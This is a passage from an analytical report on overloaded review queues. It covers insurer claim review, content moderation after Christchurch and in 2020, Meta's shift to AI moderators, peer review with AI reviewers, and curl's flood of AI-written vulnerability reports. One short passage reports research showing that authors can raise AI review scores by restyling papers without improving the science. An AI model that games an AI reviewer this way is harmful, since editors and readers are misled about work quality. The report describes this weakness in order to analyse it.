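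Health insurers allow a sharper comparison. They pay the claims under some policies, while for many large employers they only process the claims and the employer pays. The same doctors may review both kinds on the same day, and so face the same queue. If they deny similar claims more often when the insurer pays, the queue does not explain the difference. The comparison would need to adjust for differences between the plans, and for contracts that give the insurer a share of what it saves an employer. A regulator could make this comparison with claim-level records, including how many seconds each reviewer spent, and could then have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

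## Case reports: content moderation

A health insurer keeps its money while a claim is undecided, whereas a social media post awaiting a decision stays online unless software removes it first. Platforms can switch within hours between leaving undecided posts up and having software remove them. YouTube and Facebook lost many of their reviewers in 2020 and published figures from before and after the loss.

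### How a platform's queue works

The most detailed public account of such a queue comes from Facebook, now Meta. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the program the company used to simulate its review teams. Meta has since handed much of the review work to AI, but the basic design still helps explain the cases below.

Posts entered the queue when users reported them or software flagged them. If someone reported a whole page, the system could create a separate item for each post on it. Two reports of the same post at different times also created two items. The system sorted items by language, region and suspected violation, and reviewers took only items they had the skills to review. A reviewer could clear the post, act against it or pass it to a colleague. This took anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes.

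Teams this specialised can absorb little extra work. In one simulation, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Adding one queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and reduced their spare time from 59 hours to 7. Average latency rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

Facebook ranked waiting items by the harm a review would prevent for each minute it took. This is the cμ rule, with a post's expected views and severity as the cost of delay. But nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has looked at it, and its audience may grow while it waits, so the system could reorder the queue as new information came in. One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested was

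score = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

where each p is the probability that the post concerns civic matters, health or Covid-19, and each w is the weight the company gives that subject. With weights of 4, a post that will probably get 10,000 views and is 90% likely to be about health scores 36,000. It goes ahead of a holiday video with 30,000 expected views.

Software may also decide whether a post enters the queue, as in Lykouris and Weng's model. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system at Meta that combines the scores of several classifiers and adjusts the combination as trends change. Volunteer moderators on Reddit choose the order in which they review reports. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some put reports from people ahead of those from software, while others cared only about emptying the queue.

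Makhijani and colleagues write that Facebook's arrival rates did not match what its reviewers could process. The company could raise an item's priority as it aged, or reserve a share of reviewers' time for lower-ranked queues, so that low-ranked posts still reached a reviewer, but either measure delays the review of urgent items.

How a platform treats an unreviewed post depends on how the post came to its attention. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, YouTube acts on a video that users have flagged only after a person has reviewed it, so a flagged video stays up by default. Software removes spam and new copies of videos that reviewers have already judged to break the rules. Users can appeal a removal, which sends the post back for review as rework.

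### Christchurch: a copy every second

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Other people re-uploaded the video. YouTube received copies as fast as one a second, according to 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019). Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, an average of 17 a second. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 got past its filter, according to Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*.

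YouTube's software normally flagged suspect videos for people to review. During the surge in uploads of the New Zealand shooting video, YouTube also let the software remove videos, according to Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019). Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, said in an interview carried by The Independent that staff had worked through the night, but each time they took down a copy, another appeared. The company then cut off human review and disabled some search functions.

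Delay probably mattered more than a shortage of reviewer hours. If a person needs a minute to check a clip, one clip a second keeps 60 people busy, and YouTube had a moderation team of about 10,000 the following year. A team of that size could have checked the clips even if the software also flagged many news reports and other lookalikes. But while a copy is online, viewers can download it and upload it again, so slow review raises the arrival rate. Many uploaders also altered the video to get past the detection software.

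Wrongly removing a video did less harm than leaving a copy of the attack footage online. If leaving a copy online is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful removal, software should remove any clip with more than about a 5% chance of being a copy. YouTube can restore a news report, but nobody can undo the harm to people who have watched the killings or recognised a relative. Three days after the attack, when human review was still off, Digital Trends reported that YouTube encouraged uploaders to file for reinstatement if they thought it had made a mistake. By then a news report would have lost much of its audience.

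Relying on uploaders to request reinstatement also assumes that they can. In 2017 YouTube wrongly removed videos documenting the war in Syria. A human rights technologist quoted in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* called such footage "the richest source of information about human rights violations in closed societies". Someone who filmed an attack and then fled or lost internet access may never learn that the video was removed.

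### Spring 2020: two defaults

In March 2020 the pandemic forced platforms to send most of their reviewers home, so review capacity fell suddenly while posts kept arriving. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, leaving up more videos that broke the rules, or let software remove more videos without review, including some that broke no rule. It chose the second option, and accepted the lowest accuracy in enforcing its rules on violent extremism and child safety.

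Facebook relied more on software and kept its remaining reviewers for the most harmful posts, without making any such general choice. Its results varied by type of harm. In the table, acting on a post usually means removing it but can also mean covering it with a warning.

| Posts the platform acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all videos | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
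| YouTube, violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Facebook, suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 |

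The first-quarter total for YouTube comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million instead, which is more consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook vice-president Rosen (2020) attributes the declines in self-harm and child exploitation cases to the loss of reviewers. Facebook relied on people to judge these posts and to supply the examples its software uses to find and remove near-identical ones, so losing a reviewer can also reduce automatic removals. Software could recognise more hate speech without help, but Rosen credits much of that increase to better detection in several languages, so the pandemic doesn't fully explain it.

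The Instagram figures are the best evidence that the lack of reviewers caused the declines. By the third quarter, when many reviewers were working again, the number of posts Instagram acted on was back at 1.3 million for self-harm and 1.0 million for child exploitation, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). The evidence for Facebook itself is weaker. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) shows that its self-harm figure had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019.

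### What appeals revealed

Appeals to YouTube rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to MyJoyOnline, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube restored about 161,000 videos, four times as many as in the previous quarter.

Removing content first and reviewing it on appeal saves a great deal of reviewer time. If a review takes ten minutes, checking all 11.4 million removals would have occupied about 3,700 full-time reviewers for the quarter, compared with about 100 for the appeals.

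The 161,000 restored videos are probably a small part of the wrongful removals, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube reported that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. If the software removed even a fifth of those without review, there would have been several hundred thousand wrongful removals. YouTube also stopped giving strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. This made each mistake less harmful to uploaders but also gave them less reason to appeal.

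Facebook largely closed its appeals queue. Users could register disagreement, but the company told them it probably wouldn't review a post a second time. EFF, a digital rights group, compared Instagram's figures for posts removed as terrorist content in two quarters. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts, received 8,100 appeals and restored 690 posts. In the second, it removed more than 380,000, received no appeals and restored 70.

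Over the same three months, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200. EFF attributes the difference from Instagram to appeals, which it believes were still open on Facebook. But Gizmodo found no sign that Facebook had processed any appeal in that category. More likely, the company noticed that its software had made the same mistake many times and restored the posts in bulk. Bulk restoration can correct the errors of a faulty rule without appeals, but it doesn't help someone whose post the software misjudged for an unusual reason.

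In September 2020 YouTube went back to using more human moderators after its software had removed too many borderline videos, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). It assigned returning reviewers where they would make the most difference. YouTube relied less on automatic removal once they were back, so its earlier reliance on software looks like a response to a real shortage of reviewers.

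### Replacing reviewers with AI

Six years later Meta is reducing human review by choice. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside firms for review. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports a target of more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported that this would save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality.

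In November, employees told the Guardian that some teams had half their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

Both accounts may be true. Average accuracy can rise while results in a smaller language get worse, and the remaining reviewers can become busier while software does more of the work. Suppose software takes over the easiest half of the posts, which had used a third of reviewers' time, and the company then halves the team. Reviewers who were busy 75% of the time would now be busy all the time.

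Software errors also come in batches, because a faulty model makes the same mistake on every similar account at once, while human reviewers make different mistakes on different days. If an update wrongly suspends 100,000 accounts in a day and half the owners appeal, reviewing the appeals at ten minutes each would take 100 people about two working weeks. The group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, though some of the rise may come from more people reporting their cases.

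According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its AI moderators partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new examples of its software's mistakes.

### Appeals that platforms don't answer

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent certified body. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains that one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its own moderation decisions. Users pay nothing to file.

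Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre received about 12,400 disputes that it could consider. It received about nine times as many in March 2026 as in April 2025. The centre asks the platform for the disputed post, and if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour. About 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions were default decisions.

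| What the user disputed | Default decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | 1,200 | 600 | 52% |
| A post left online | 1,100 | 2,100 | 63% |

For suspended accounts, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. YouTube sent nothing during the centre's first reporting period, arguing that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to Columbia Gorge News. The two have since agreed on how to share data.

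A default decision rarely gives users what they asked for, because the centre's decisions don't bind platforms. When Meta doesn't respond to the centre, the user wins the dispute, but Meta can keep the account closed. The user may therefore get nothing, unlike a California developer whose permit deadline has passed. Platforms lose little by ignoring a request. Making default decisions binding would give them a strong reason to respond, but it would also let spammers recover accounts by filing more disputes than a platform could handle.

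The centre would have trouble if platforms cooperated fully. It would have had to examine about three and a half times as many cases, and its decisions already take 65 days on average. By then, most harmful posts will have reached nearly all their audience.

The last column of the table doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to file. Organisations that monitor hate speech filed many of the disputes about posts left online, and they can pick clear examples. The 35% for suspensions comes from the few cases where the platform supplied the post, and platforms may have found it easier to do so when the violation was obvious.

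AI-generated posts add cases that copy detection can't settle. Matching software could remove copies of the Christchurch video because people had already judged the original, but a newly generated video has no original to match, so a classifier or a person has to judge each one. In March 2026 a media development charity disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to read a false script about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The charity had seen many similar videos. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April.

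### Which harms get which default

The severity of a harm doesn't by itself determine what a platform does by default with content its reviewers can't get to. In spring 2020, YouTube removed more videos that might endanger children, while the number of posts Instagram acted on for child nudity or exploitation fell by half. YouTube was willing to let software remove doubtful videos without review, but Facebook, which owns Instagram, still needed people to judge such posts.

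Platforms most readily default to removing spam, known extremist footage and other material that software can recognise from earlier examples. Posts whose meaning depends on language or context tend to stay up. The Slovak group digiQ sent the centre hate speech that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. When the centre saw the posts, it ruled against the platform in 84% of cases. Meta has focused its own searches on illegal and severe content such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, so milder violations are more likely to stay up until someone reports them. Even for fraud, the centre ruled against platforms in 36 of 45 disputes about posts left online.

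The two defaults also differ in who notices a mistake. Uploaders usually learn of a removal and can appeal, which is how YouTube counted 161,000 errors. Nobody is notified when a harmful post stays up, so platforms estimate the number of such posts by having people check samples, which takes reviewer time. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook prioritized removing harmful content and so could not estimate how often users saw nudity or graphic violence. If a platform leaves posts up by default, a shortage of reviewers can therefore increase the number of harmful posts that stay up and also prevent the platform from estimating that number.

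Suspending an account needs a separate rule from removing content. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all of the channel's videos, and the owner may also lose an income. Automatic removal after Christchurch was justified because the platform could easily reverse a mistake, but that argument is much weaker for suspensions. YouTube's 2020 policy allowed for this by letting software remove videos while withholding most strikes until a person had reviewed the video. Meta has promised that people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. To keep that promise during a wave of mistaken bans, it would need reviewers in reserve or a way to restore accounts in bulk.

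## Case reports: scientific papers

Insurers and platforms can hire more reviewers when work piles up, but scientific journals and conferences mostly depend on *peer review*, in which other researchers check a paper before publication, usually without pay. The reviewers are largely the same people who submit papers, so their number tends to grow with the field, but not when AI lets each researcher submit more.

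### Why reviewers can keep up with a growing field

Suppose each researcher in a field puts their name to two papers a year. Each paper has four authors and needs four reviews. Half of the researchers review, and each of them can write five reviews a year. Then

utilisation = (papers per researcher × reviews per paper) / (authors per paper × share who review × reviews each can write) = (2 × 4) / (4 × 0.5 × 5) = 0.8

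The number of researchers cancels out of the utilisation formula, so the field can double in size without lengthening its queue. But if AI lets each researcher write three papers instead of two, utilisation rises to 1.2. It also rises if AI replaces a co-author, or if many authors are newcomers who can't yet review. In the example, utilisation reaches 1 if the share of authors who review falls from 50% to 40%.

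A conference can postpone a shortage of reviewers by recruiting more of its authors to review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors for its 2026 conference, about twice as many papers as the year before, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Its programme committee tripled to 28,000, which lowered the number of papers per member, but at least two-thirds of the members had not served the previous year. If the same authors doubled their submissions, keeping the same number of papers per member would take 56,000 reviewers, three-quarters of all the authors.

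Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, rose by 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (ICLR, 2026). Some of those reviewers may have submitted no reviews, since according to the ICLR organisers' retrospective, 18,054 people wrote the 76,139 reviews.

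### How much of the growth comes from AI

The longest series comes from arXiv, the largest server for *preprints*, papers that researchers post before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions came with almost 9,000 support tickets.

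Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year up to 2024 and by 40% a year after that. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. The excess of almost 16,000 papers, 39% of the total, is a rough estimate of AI's share. This estimate is too low if AI had already raised the 2024 figure, and too high if something else, such as tougher competition for jobs, also sped up publication.

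ICLR's organisers write that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantially. But that earlier growth came largely with an increase in researchers. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions *per author* at open repositories generally, and this kind of growth adds papers without adding reviewers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana et al., 2026) cites an estimate that language models raise researchers' output by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background.

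The increase reached journals later. Submissions through ScholarOne, software that many journals use to handle manuscripts, rose by 7% in 2025, to 3.86 million, and were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Hansen (2026) reports these figures in *The Pressure Point*, written for the software's owner. Growth varied widely among journals. *Management Science*, which published Bhargava and colleagues' paper, received 22% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024.

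### Rejected because nobody could review it

On 1 December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner published a letter from a journal that had rejected a paper without review. The editors explained that submissions had risen dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) adds that he had reviewed 13 manuscripts in six months for one journal alone and was declining more requests than ever.

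The letter describes an unusually candid auto-denial. This may be better for the authors than waiting a year for the same answer, because they can submit elsewhere at once. But the paper still needs reviewers. If every journal in a field refused a fifth of its papers unread and the authors kept trying, each paper would need 1.25 submissions on average to reach a reviewer, and the field would have to write as many reviews as before. Refusing papers this way sends them to other journals, and it shortens the field's overall queue only if some authors give up.

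Editors have long rejected some papers without sending them to reviewers, a practice called *desk rejection*. In the ScholarOne data, they desk-rejected 1.69 papers for every one accepted in 2022 and now reject 2.49. Hansen takes this as a sign that the extra papers are not a boom in good science. This is probably partly right, but editors short of reviewers may also be rejecting papers they would once have sent out.

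### Limits on authors

Venues have mostly responded with admission control. The table gives the volume before and after three new limits.

| Venue | New limit | Submissions before | Submissions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two a month per submitter, three active at once | 40,363 in September | 42,152 in October |
| STOC 2027 | Five per author, with a video for each paper | About 800 | 1,665 |
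| ICLR 2027 | 20 per author, one for newcomers | About 20,000 | About 60,000 |

The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The ICLR figures come from the committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in its explanation of STOC's new rules. The committee also reports rises of 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences.

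None of the three limits reduced submissions below their earlier level, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. The limits don't affect most authors. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. The conference also limits newcomers to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the 2026 papers had no such reviewer, and 40% of those came from authors who had submitted several. Even if the limit had stopped all of those papers, it would have cut submissions by only 8%.

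The ICLR rule also creates a mild duty to review, since it rewards teams that include someone who can review in return. The organisers admit that it may tempt qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors. None of the three limits involves a fee.

arXiv's cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to everyone who wrote it, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, expects large collaborations to take turns. The cap may still help moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were using a disproportionate share of moderators' time and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result, according to Gault (2026). Total submissions don't reveal whether those waits have shortened.

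arXiv had already tried three other measures. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, in January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions still reached a record in September. SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, went further and closed its queue to most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, as Cohen (2026), its director, explains.

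One venue's rules can also add to another's load. The STOC call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the 2 November deadline. arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September, and STOC's list contained 1,665. Many STOC authors would have posted their papers anyway, and some posted them earlier or in November, but the requirement may explain part of October's record.

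STOC's video requirement is a different kind of limit because it takes time that AI can't save. An author must explain the paper on camera for 20 to 30 minutes. The STOC list's count of 1,665 dates from early November, before the videos were due, so it includes any papers that STOC later treated as withdrawn for lack of a video.

The video can also save reviewers' time, mainly on rejections. The STOC instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits, but to accept one they still have to judge the proofs. There are about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with eight at the earlier volume. If hurried reviewers tend to make the easier decision, as patent examiners seem to, they will lean towards rejection here.

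### AI as a reviewer

At the AAAI conference, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, so the system added opinions but did not save reviewers any work. In a survey that Verma describes, participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and suggested improvements, but found that they overemphasized minor issues. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered said an AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it had not.

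*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the experts' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews beat the human ones on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

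The rapidPeer experts had instructions to help authors improve their drafts rather than focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. The study therefore shows that AI writes better comments, not that it chooses better papers. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the comments led to better revisions.

Comparisons of AI and human reviews at journals have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

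AI models may accept far too many papers when they make the decision. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 computational linguistics conference, which accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The researchers gave no target acceptance rate, so a journal might partly correct this by telling the model how selective to be. All six models are also older than the one King and Worthington tested. Still, a journal that replaced auto-denial with such a reviewer's decisions would be close to auto-approval.

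Authors can also tailor their papers to AI reviewers. Ananya (2026) reports on this weakness in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, and Bhargava and colleagues cite research in which a language model raised a paper's AI review scores by rewriting its style without improving the science. Fast AI review therefore gives authors a reason to submit polished papers of little substance.

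Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes a proposal by two public health researchers to limit AI review to simpler work, such as one-off surveys, and to label the published papers. People would review complex studies and check a random sample of the rest.

### A model of a journal with an AI first reviewer

Bhargava and colleagues model a journal that has an AI system review every paper first. The authors write a short response, and human reviewers then receive the paper, the AI review and the response. The AI makes no recommendation to accept or reject.

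In the model, each paper has a true quality, which each reviewer estimates with some error. Spending longer on a paper reduces the error, with diminishing returns. The editor averages the estimates of m reviewers. If one reviewer's estimate has variance v, the average has variance v/m, which measures how far it tends to be from the true quality. The editor chooses an acceptable variance for the average, and this determines how long each review takes. The journal's capacity is its total reviewer hours divided by the hours each paper needs. As submissions approach capacity, the editor has to accept longer waits or worse decisions.

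With AI, each reviewer's report becomes a mixture, with weight w on the AI review and 1 − w on the reviewer's own judgment. The variance of the editor's estimate becomes

w² × v_AI + (1 − w)² × v/m

where v_AI is the variance of the AI's estimate. More reviewers reduce the second term but not the first, because they have all read the same AI review and share its errors.

In the paper's example, three reviewers without AI produce a variance of 0.476. The AI's estimate has a variance of 2, compared with 1.43 for a single reviewer. Two reviewers who share the same total time and put a weight of 0.2 on the AI review reach 0.463. An AI that is worse than the reviewers can still help because its errors are independent of theirs.

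Bhargava and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to having fewer reviewers with more time each, but their formula implies the opposite. Keeping all three reviewers, with the same total time and the same AI review, lowers the variance to 0.385, because diminishing returns make three short reviews more informative than two long ones. To match the original variance of 0.476, two reviewers with AI need 9% less total time than three without it, and three reviewers with AI need 36% less. Dropping a reviewer makes more sense in practice than in the model, since every reviewer has to read the paper before forming a view and good reviewers are hard to find.

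The benefit also depends on how much reviewers trust the AI. With the same weak AI, the two reviewers beat the original three only if they give it a weight w between about 0.15 and 0.31. At a weight of 0.5, the variance is 0.65, much worse than without AI. The journal can't set this weight directly, and reviewers in a hurry may give the AI too much weight, as participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment did under a timer. A more accurate AI would widen the safe range.

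The model assumes that neither people nor AI lean towards acceptance or rejection. If the AI is as lenient as the models Verma tested, its leniency will affect every report, and averaging more reports won't remove it. The comparison may also make the present system look better than it is, because it treats human reviewers as independent. In a survey Verma cites, more than half of researchers had used AI tools while reviewing, so some of them may already share the same AI's errors without the editor knowing. Bhargava and colleagues suggest withholding the journal's AI review from a random group of reviewers so that the editor can measure how much it sways the others.

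They test none of this at a working journal, and their formula for response time, 1/(capacity − arrivals), isn't a forecast because it ignores the weeks a paper spends on a reviewer's desk. For a journal that can handle 6,000 papers a year and receives 5,735, as *Management Science* did in 2025, it gives a response time of under a day and a half. Their capacity estimate is more useful. If three reviewers with AI need 36% less time per paper, the journal can handle 56% more papers. That would absorb a little over two years of growth in submissions at 22% a year, provided that quicker decisions didn't attract even more.

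## Case reports: software vulnerability reports, code changes and agent permissions

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, like peer reviewers, and strangers can send them work at any time. Developers also fill their own review queues when they use AI to write code or run AI agents that ask permission before acting. A developer who ignores an agent's request holds up their own work, while a maintainer who ignores a stranger's report may never notice the consequences. If this difference matters, overloaded reviewers will probably tend to reject work from outsiders and approve the output of their own AI.

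### Bug reports from strangers

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In 2019 the project started a *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays people who report security flaws, on the platform HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, described the project's queue of vulnerability reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The project received about two reports a week. About 5% described a genuine vulnerability, and about 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports written with a language model. Three or four of the seven people on the security team looked at each report, spending half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per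 genuine vulnerability, since only one report in 20 was genuine. Some of the team had about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried to discourage careless reporters. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. He considered a fee, refundable for good reports, but thought it would be hostile for an open project and had no way to collect it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

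The volume of reports then doubled rather than falling, and by April the worthless reports had almost disappeared, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). The table also includes a later surge, reported in Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

| Period | New reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week | 15–16% |
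| A week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | – |

The bounty ended around the time AI tools became much better, so the figures can't isolate the effect of removing the reward. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and about two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, so the tools are probably the main cause.

Reports of genuine vulnerabilities rose from about one every ten weeks to about one a week. Each takes longer to handle than a false report, because somebody has to verify the flaw, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which version introduced it, and write a public advisory. The fix itself is usually quick. In an October talk, Stenberg (2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*) put the handling time at hours to days per issue and said that better reports take longer.

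Better reports also rule out the simplest remedy, which is to discard everything written by AI. In 2025 that would have saved the team a lot of time and lost little. Now every report involves AI to some extent, and Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

### A month without reports

From 1 July to 3 August 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts, according to the announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). curl can issue *CVE* numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws, and the scheme's rules require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg thought an emergency was unlikely, and none occurred. The maintainers rested and caught up on a backlog of code changes, and several other projects took a break too, according to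 *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026).

A closure postpones reports but doesn't remove any flaws. Stenberg wrote in an email on 5 September that the team still had an "extensive queue". A week later he had cleared it and confirmed 13 vulnerabilities, but then more reports arrived. According to his email of 18 September, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities so far in 2026 and had at least 20 more pending, compared with a May forecast of 55 for the whole year.

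The quiet July was also partly luck. By mid-September somebody had reported a flaw so serious that the project brought its next release forward to 14 October, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. curl had published two flaws of that severity since 2021. Three in almost six years is one every 23 months, so at that rate a one-month closure has about a 4% chance of delaying such a report. The chance is probably higher now that more people search curl's code with AI.

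### Sharing the work and raising the bar

The October surge led curl to change who reviews vulnerability reports. Since 26 October, the project has told reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws on its public GitHub page, where anyone can help assess and fix them. These make up more than 90% of submissions. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes more people will share it. However, the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

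The curl team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE scheme has an appeals process, so if curl refuses a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another organisation will issue one. Few other queues have this limit on auto-denial. The team instead raised its threshold, and now treats far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, which don't need an advisory. This resembles the threshold in Wang and Rachev's model, which rises with the backlog.

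A few days later curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS-Scanner, a service run by the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source code for flaws. curl had signed up for it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
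| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, and two weeks later 11 of the problems were still waiting for a fix. Some reports came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. The service had rated one finding as medium and the other 44 as low, so the ratings couldn't help the team pick out the four other vulnerabilities. As far as Stenberg can tell, no user has ever run into most of the problems found this way. He may withdraw curl from the service if the findings stay this trivial.

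### The vulnerability database

Every flaw that curl confirms adds work to another queue. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists published CVEs. Its analysts *enrich* the entries, which means adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

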